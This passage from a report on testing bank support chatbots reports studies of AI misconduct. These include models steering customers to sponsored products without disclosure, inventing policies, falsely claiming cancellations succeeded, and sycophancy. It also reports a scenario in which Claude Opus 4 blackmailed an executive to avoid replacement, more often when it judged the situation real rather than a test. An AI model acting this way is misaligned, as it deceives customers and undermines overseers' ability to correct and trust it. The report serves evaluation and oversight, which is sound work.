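None of the testing frameworks described so far lists hidden commercial steering as a risk. Britain's Consumer Duty could cover it, and the FTC can treat an undisclosed paid ranking as deceptive. The subject became more urgent in early 2026, when OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI and Microsoft both say that sponsored content should not influence their chatbots' ordinary answers, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Support chatbots have always had a similar problem, because they recommend their own company's products.

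Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged but did not require them to favour airlines that paid the company commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (49%).

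In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statement about either flight's price, duration or stops, so every reply would have passed an accuracy test that checked only these facts. In a result particularly relevant to banks, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71% of the time.

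Customers can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that asking for a comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%, although it did not solve the problem of harmful products. Few customers would know to ask for one, but a bank could make its chatbot show such a table whenever it recommends an account.

Steering also changes what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people pick a book to keep.

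| How participants met the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| A chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| A chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. Fewer than a quarter of the people who used a persuasive chatbot without labels reported noticing any bias. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were no worse than the others on average, so the experiment shows how well persuasion works but not how much it harms people.

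A bank could measure steering by giving 200 customer profiles to two copies of its chatbot, one with the real instructions and one with the commercial instructions removed. If the first recommends the premium account to 90 customers and the second to 40, the commercial instructions led to 50 more premium recommendations, a quarter of all profiles. The bank would also need to work out the cheapest suitable account for each profile, because both copies may have the same bias from its marketing material.

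### Emotional reliance

NIST's generative AI profile warns of emotional entanglement, and China's rules on human-like services and the American companion laws address dependence. Researchers mostly measure dependence with questionnaires. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT used one scale for loneliness and another for emotional dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports their trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations.

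People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. Participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. OpenAI also used software to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. An average score could easily hide these people. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research in which some users of companion chatbots report both less loneliness and more problematic use, so a loneliness score could mislead too.

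Reliance takes weeks to develop, so a test before release can only check for conduct that encourages it, such as telling a customer that the chatbot will miss them. Such a test is probably enough for a plain support chatbot. If the chatbot has a personality and a memory, the bank should also monitor how many customers keep returning without a banking question, and look at the heaviest users separately.

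### Keeping what customers say confidential

More frameworks cover confidentiality than any of the other four properties. NIST's framework, Singapore's starter kit and China's standard all include it, and data protection law applies as well. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, tests it with simulated company records. The model should refuse requests for other customers' details, internal operating data and confidential company knowledge. Without explicit guidelines, the models almost never refused. Adding guidelines to the system prompt helped, but often made the models worse at their ordinary tasks, so a bank should measure both confidentiality and task performance.

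The later *DUMA-Bench* (2026) makes the request harder to recognise. A support agent holds case files that mix shareable and restricted records, and someone who invokes a regulator demands the "full package". The agent must hand over the permitted parts and leave out the rest. The benchmark has only four such tasks, too few for a pass to mean much, since a chatbot that leaked data in a fifth of these conversations would still have a 41% chance of passing all four (0.8⁴). To be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 1%, a bank would need 299 randomly chosen attempts without a leak.

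Neither benchmark covers what the bank does with a conversation afterwards, such as passing the transcript to its sales team. Testers could check this by mentioning an invented illness in a trial conversation and then searching the bank's marketing systems for it.

### When the bank profits from the failure

A bank that commissions these tests may not want its chatbot to pass, because it can earn more when the chatbot promotes expensive products. Suppose 10,000 customers a year ask the chatbot which account to open, and the premium account costs €60 a year more than the basic one. If active promotion worked as well for accounts as it did for books, the share choosing the premium account would be about 34 percentage points higher than with a neutral list, bringing in roughly €206,000 more in the first year. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for bank accounts, but even a tenth of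 it would bring in about €20,600. That would pay for a good deal of testing, but the bank has no financial reason to commission it.

The bank's usual measurements would not reveal the problem either. Companies often show two versions of a chatbot to different customers and keep the one that sells more. *TourMart* (2026), a study of travel chatbots, explains that this comparison can't show whether a chatbot matched customers with more suitable products or successfully steered them, because both appear as sales.

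An outside tester who reads the system prompt still has to examine the chatbot's recommendations, because the model may not follow the prompt. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

The model's developer, which earns nothing directly from premium accounts, can also protect customers from the bank. KnownLieBench suggests that some models will refuse to lie for a company even when told to. A bank that wanted to reassure its customers could choose such a model and publish its test results.

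### Persuading a customer to stay

Suppose the bank adds one sentence to its chatbot's instructions: "Keep customers from closing their accounts." A customer writes that she wants to close hers because a rival charges less.

When a customer asks to close her account, the chatbot may reasonably tell her that she would lose her savings rate, if that is true, and offer her a cheaper account. She might be glad to know about both, and her request does not clearly rule out an offer. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) illustrates this ambiguity with AI agents that cancel subscriptions on people's behalf. Some agents accepted a discount or a pause when their instructions said only to cancel, but none did so in 1,343 attempts where the user had ruled out offers in advance.

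Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to close her account and declines its offer to stay, but it makes a second offer, then a third. Persuasion stops being legitimate at about this point, because she has given a clear answer and the chatbot is now only making it harder to leave. In Britain, the Consumer Duty forbids unreasonable barriers, and the FCA expects leaving a product to be as easy as buying it. EU law on unfair commercial practices treats onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice. A test could have 100 simulated customers refuse the first offer, then count how many get their accounts closed without hearing another.

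Next, the chatbot tells her that the team will be sad to lose her. This appeal to guilt contains no false statement about her account, so a test like KnownLieBench would miss it. A grader looking for dark patterns might catch it. The AI Act's ban probably would not apply, and the outcome under the Consumer Duty would depend on how a supervisor interpreted good faith.

Finally, the chatbot claims that only a branch can close the account. If the bank's rules allow other ways to close it, this is a lie that consumer law forbids almost everywhere, and KnownLieBench was designed to find such lies. In its subscription cases, 95% of the lies involved an invented policy. The tester should also check the account at the end, because in 184 of the 440 *SovereignPA-Bench* attempts that failed to cancel a subscription, the agent told the user that it had succeeded.

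The bank's instruction in the system prompt mentions none of these tactics, so a regulator could find it unobjectionable until they read the conversations.

### Whether raters agree well enough for a pass mark

Sceptics doubt that tests can set a pass mark for properties like these, because they depend on values and context. The same sympathetic reply may be kind to a bereaved customer but flattering to one trying to avoid a fair charge. Users also disagree. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), most participants rejected manipulative chatbot behaviour, but a smaller group accepted it for comfort or convenience, and one participant enjoyed the unexpected personal questions that others found intrusive.

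Agreement among raters depends heavily on the question, although supporters of a pass mark reply that raters with clear instructions agree well enough. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three people judged whether a model's answer had given in to the user, with a kappa of 0.87. When raters sorted the ways a model's reasoning had drifted, agreement fell to between 0.35 and 0.46. KnownLieBench's automated grader matched the human consensus on lies 92.8% of the time. It disagreed with people in about a third of cases on whether the chatbot had used pressure or urgency, and the researchers left that measure out of their verdicts.

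Judgements about a reply's message fall in between. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), people judged whether each of 300 replies suggested that the user had done something wrong. They agreed with each other 75.2% of the time.

Judging how sycophantic a reply is is even harder than judging whether it is sycophantic. Trained raters in *FIGS* (2026) gave the same score on a four-point scale only 53–55% of the time, although 91.9% of their sycophancy scores were within a point of each other. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.58 on whether a reply was sycophantic and 0.21 on how sycophantic it was. Its raters were few and were not independent of the author. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tested AI tutors, found that AI judges also disagreed in 9–14% of cases, mostly where a reply mixed empathy with correction.

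Most of these figures show that people agree when they can compare a reply with a record, such as the customer's entitlement or the model's earlier answer, and disagree when they have to judge tone or degree. A regulator could therefore set pass marks now for lies about what a customer is owed, leaks of restricted data, offers repeated after a refusal and undisclosed commissions. It would still have to make a value judgement about how many offers are too many, as governments do when they set speed limits.

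Until automated graders improve, publishing chatbots' flattery scores would be more sensible than setting a limit they must meet. In *The Granularity Gap*, the automated grader missed three of the nine replies that people called sycophantic. If graders generally missed a third of such replies, a chatbot that flattered customers in 7.5% of its replies would score 5% and just meet a 5% limit.

| Property | Rules or guidance that name it | Existing test | Official pass mark |
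|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from sycophancy | California's SB 1119 (children), China's rules on human-like services | Questions with a mistaken belief attached, quarrels told from both sides | None |
| Freedom from manipulation | EU AI Act and code of practice, China's rules on human-like services | *DarkBench*, KnownLieBench, experiments on people's choices | None |
| No hidden commercial steering | No testing framework; Britain's Consumer Duty and American advertising law could cover it | Choices between sponsored and cheaper products | None |
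| No cultivated emotional reliance | NIST's generative AI profile, China's rules on human-like services, American companion laws | Dependence questionnaires, usage data | None |
| Confidentiality | NIST's framework, Singapore's kit, China's standard, data protection law | *CRMArena-Pro*, *DUMA-Bench* | None of its own; China's 90% mark includes privacy, averaged with other risks |

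## Whether test results still hold after release

Even after running all these tests, a bank could not be sure that its chatbot would treat customers months later as it had treated testers on a particular day. Sceptics of pre-release testing often cite the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, because it had done well in most of the company's checks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

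OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. In this stage of training, the model writes replies, a set of "reward signals" rates them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

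| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some thought it "slightly off" |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

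None of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against the good scores and launched the update because the trial users liked it.

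By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

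OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI is the main source for what happened before the launch, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

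The OpenAI case is weaker evidence against pre-release testing than it seems. Testers can detect sycophancy before release, for example by checking whether a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and OpenAI's experts had noticed that something was wrong. The trial with real users didn't help because it measured whether they liked the update.

### What a clean test can rule out

Even a test that measures the right thing can miss a rare failure. Suppose the bank runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the bank can't rule out with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

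(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit is about 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 conversations. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to 10 failures in 100,000 conversations, the bank would need about 30,000 clean tests.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble customers' conversations, but usually neither is true. Suppose the 1,000 tests are 20 questions, each worded 50 ways. If the wording doesn't affect whether the chatbot fails, the bank has in effect run only 20 tests, and the limit rises to about 14%.

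Unrepresentative tests can be worse, because they can make the limit meaningless. Suppose 5% of customers ask about situations that the testers never considered, and the chatbot fails a tenth of them. It will fail 500 times in 100,000 conversations, even if it never fails anyone else. The bank could run a million more tests of the same kind without finding the problem.

### The same applications tested in three ways

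NIST compared different kinds of test in a pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to describe television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan journeys. These harmless tasks represented more serious ones. For example, a spoiler stood for confidential information, and an invented landmark stood for any falsehood that a model states confidently.

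NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing: model testing, red teaming and field testing. In model testing, the application answered a fixed list of three to eight prompts for each task. Any adult living in the United States could enter the qualifying round for the red teaming, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed.

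Trained assessors then read the conversations and rated them for signs of unreliability. Red teamers and field testers also gave their opinions. NIST published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Assessors: fixed prompts | Assessors: red teaming | Assessors: field testing | Field testers' own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
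| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

The travel planner and the television guide looked safer with the fixed prompts than in ordinary use, and the meal planner looked riskier. A bank therefore couldn't correct its test results by adding a standard margin.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed faults that the assessors noticed, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled the way people plan meals. Missed faults can't explain the whole gap, because the assessors also found less risk in the field conversations than in the replies to the fixed prompts.

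The pilot was small: only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers gave opinions, and the scores come without a margin of error. The field testers were volunteers with set tasks rather than customers with a problem to solve. The pilot is good evidence that the three methods can disagree, but it can't show which of them best predicts what happens after release. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning more evaluations of this kind.

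### Election answers and the version under test

Before the US elections of November 2026, a nonprofit tested seven chatbots and AI search services already in public use. The researchers used common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9% could cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

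According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards probably explain little of Claude's error rate, but the October announcement doesn't give separate figures for the two interfaces.

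Meta had made a similar objection in 2024 to a test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, in which the company's Llama 2 model told users that Californians could vote by text message. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the testers had not used the product the public uses. States United's *AI and Elections* avoided this dispute by testing the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI, including through a Google account with a history of visiting sites sceptical of elections. A bank can likewise run its final tests through the chat window its customers will see.

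The election test had no scores from before release to compare with, so it can't show whether the services got worse. An error rate also doesn't directly measure harm. Britain's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with chatbots learned about as much as people who used ordinary search engines. That is reassuring about general knowledge, but a wrong answer could still cause a voter to miss a deadline.

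### Long conversations and different users

Many tests end after one reply, but a customer disputing a payment may exchange dozens of messages with the chatbot. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a conversation with 30 replies has a 26% chance of containing at least one.

The chance of error can also rise during a conversation. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce found that 15 models performed 39% worse on average on the same tasks when a simulated user revealed the details over several messages instead of all at once. The models often made an early assumption and did not recover from it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Newer models may do better, but a bank can easily check this by repeating its test questions at the end of a long exchange.

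Customers may also differ from the people who wrote the tests. In the election research, 32% of answers to voting questions asked in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A company that tested only in English would not have seen this difference. A bank could compare its testers with its customers by language, age and reason for getting in touch, then add tests for the groups it missed.

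### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had models classify 1,000 conversations as coming from tests or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Anthropic's experiments that year suggest that whether a model treats a situation as a test can affect its behaviour. The company put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. The stated belief may not have caused the difference, since the researchers did not assign it at random. The scenario was also extreme, and nobody has shown a gap of this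 size in a support chatbot's answers about fees.

A bank should still make its test customers realistic, with typing errors, missing details and plausible account histories. It could also send test customers to the live chatbot after launch, as shops do with mystery shoppers, and compare the results with the pre-release ones.

### Updates after the test

A test score applies only to the version tested, and developers can replace versions quickly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before it withdrew the April 2025 update.

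The election services also changed while researchers were studying them. In a 20 October update, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now received voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. A score from early October might therefore be too low for either service by election day.

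A chatbot that searches the web can start giving different answers even if nobody updates it. The polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted on 20 October that it had fabricated survey data. By then, according to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026), its false figures had reached AI services' answers about 15 election races. A test in May could not have found this fault because the firm only began publishing polls in June. A bank's chatbot is safer if it searches only the bank's documents, but its answers can still change when those documents do.

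### Staged launches, monitoring and retesting

In a staged launch, a company opens the service to a few customers first and expands it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 1,000. If the bank opens the chatbot to everyone, the fault will affect about 100 customers in the first 100,000 conversations. Pausing after 5,000 conversations would limit that to about five customers, and the fault would almost certainly have appeared by then.

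The bank benefits only if someone notices. In the foreign payment fee example, 3% of affected customers complained. At that rate, the chatbot could give wrong answers in about 10% of 1,000 conversations without anyone complaining. Checking a random sample is much more sensitive. If the chatbot began to mislead 5% of customers, an employee who checked 100 random conversations would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. The bank would have to remove personal details first, or the monitoring could breach customers' confidentiality.

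The main frameworks differ on what must happen after release.

| Framework | Monitoring | Incident reports | Reassessment after changes | Covers the bank's support chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required from December 2027 | Serious incidents, to the authorities | After a substantial modification | No |
| China's 2023 measures and 2025 standard | Test questions updated at least monthly | Illegal content, to the authorities | After important updates | Depends on "public opinion attributes" |
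| California's SB 1119 | Regular audits, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 | Yearly report under SB 243 | Before a material update | No, if used only for customer service |
| Singapore's MAS guidelines | Expected from October 2028 | Separate rules for serious IT incidents | Expected from October 2028 | Yes, but not legally binding |
| Britain's Consumer Duty | Firms must monitor customers' outcomes | Significant breaches, to the FCA | No specific trigger | Yes |
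| NIST's framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Only if the bank adopts it |

None of these frameworks requires a staged launch. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's circular comes closest, since the regulator expects banks to keep a person in control during the early stages. The FCA's live testing scheme is voluntary.

The EU's duties are the most detailed, but they would not apply to most support failures even if the AI Act covered the bank's chatbot. A serious incident means, broadly, death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An unexpected €20 fee would not count, however many customers paid it. Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident.

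When the bank retests the chatbot after an update, it should also compare the answers one by one, because the total score can stay the same while the errors change. If the chatbot got 12 of 200 questions wrong both before and after the update, the second 12 could be different questions, including one about the deadline for disputing a payment.

### Customers as test subjects

Some people conclude that pre-release tests matter less than what a company does after launch, because real customers ask questions that testers never think of and a company can correct a chatbot within hours, unlike a car or a drug. OpenAI's experience supports part of this argument. The company admits that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems, and it detected the sycophantic update within days of release.

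The objection is that customers haven't agreed to help find a company's mistakes. A bank's customers usually don't know that they are among the first 5,000, and the bank learns from failures that harm them. The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users before OpenAI withdrew it, and returning to the older version on Tuesday could not reverse any decision a user had made on the update's advice that weekend.

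How much a bank can safely leave to monitoring depends on whether it can find the people affected and put things right. If the chatbot misstates a fee, the bank can search its records and refund everyone who relied on the answer. It can't do much for a customer whose confidential details have reached a fraudster, or for one in crisis who got a cruel reply, so it should test for those failures before any customer uses the chatbot. A bank that wants to learn from real use can ask for volunteers, as OpenAI planned to do, and promise to cover their losses.

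Monitoring also can't replace a test that the company could easily have run. A bank knows its own fees and can check in an afternoon whether its chatbot states them correctly, so it has no good reason to leave those errors for customers to find.

### A right answer that becomes wrong

Suppose the bank tests its chatbot in February, when card payments abroad are free. The chatbot answers every wording of the question correctly, and the bank launches it. In April the bank introduces a charge and updates its website, but nobody replaces the old price list in the chatbot's document collection. The chatbot's answer is now wrong, although its model, instructions and documents have not changed.

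A duty to retest after a substantial modification would not help, because nobody has modified the chatbot. The bank needs to retest when its products change. Whenever staff plan to change a fee, they could update the approved answer and rerun the questions about it before the new fee takes effect. The chatbot would fail this test in March, while payments abroad were still free, and the bank could replace the price list before anyone paid the charge.
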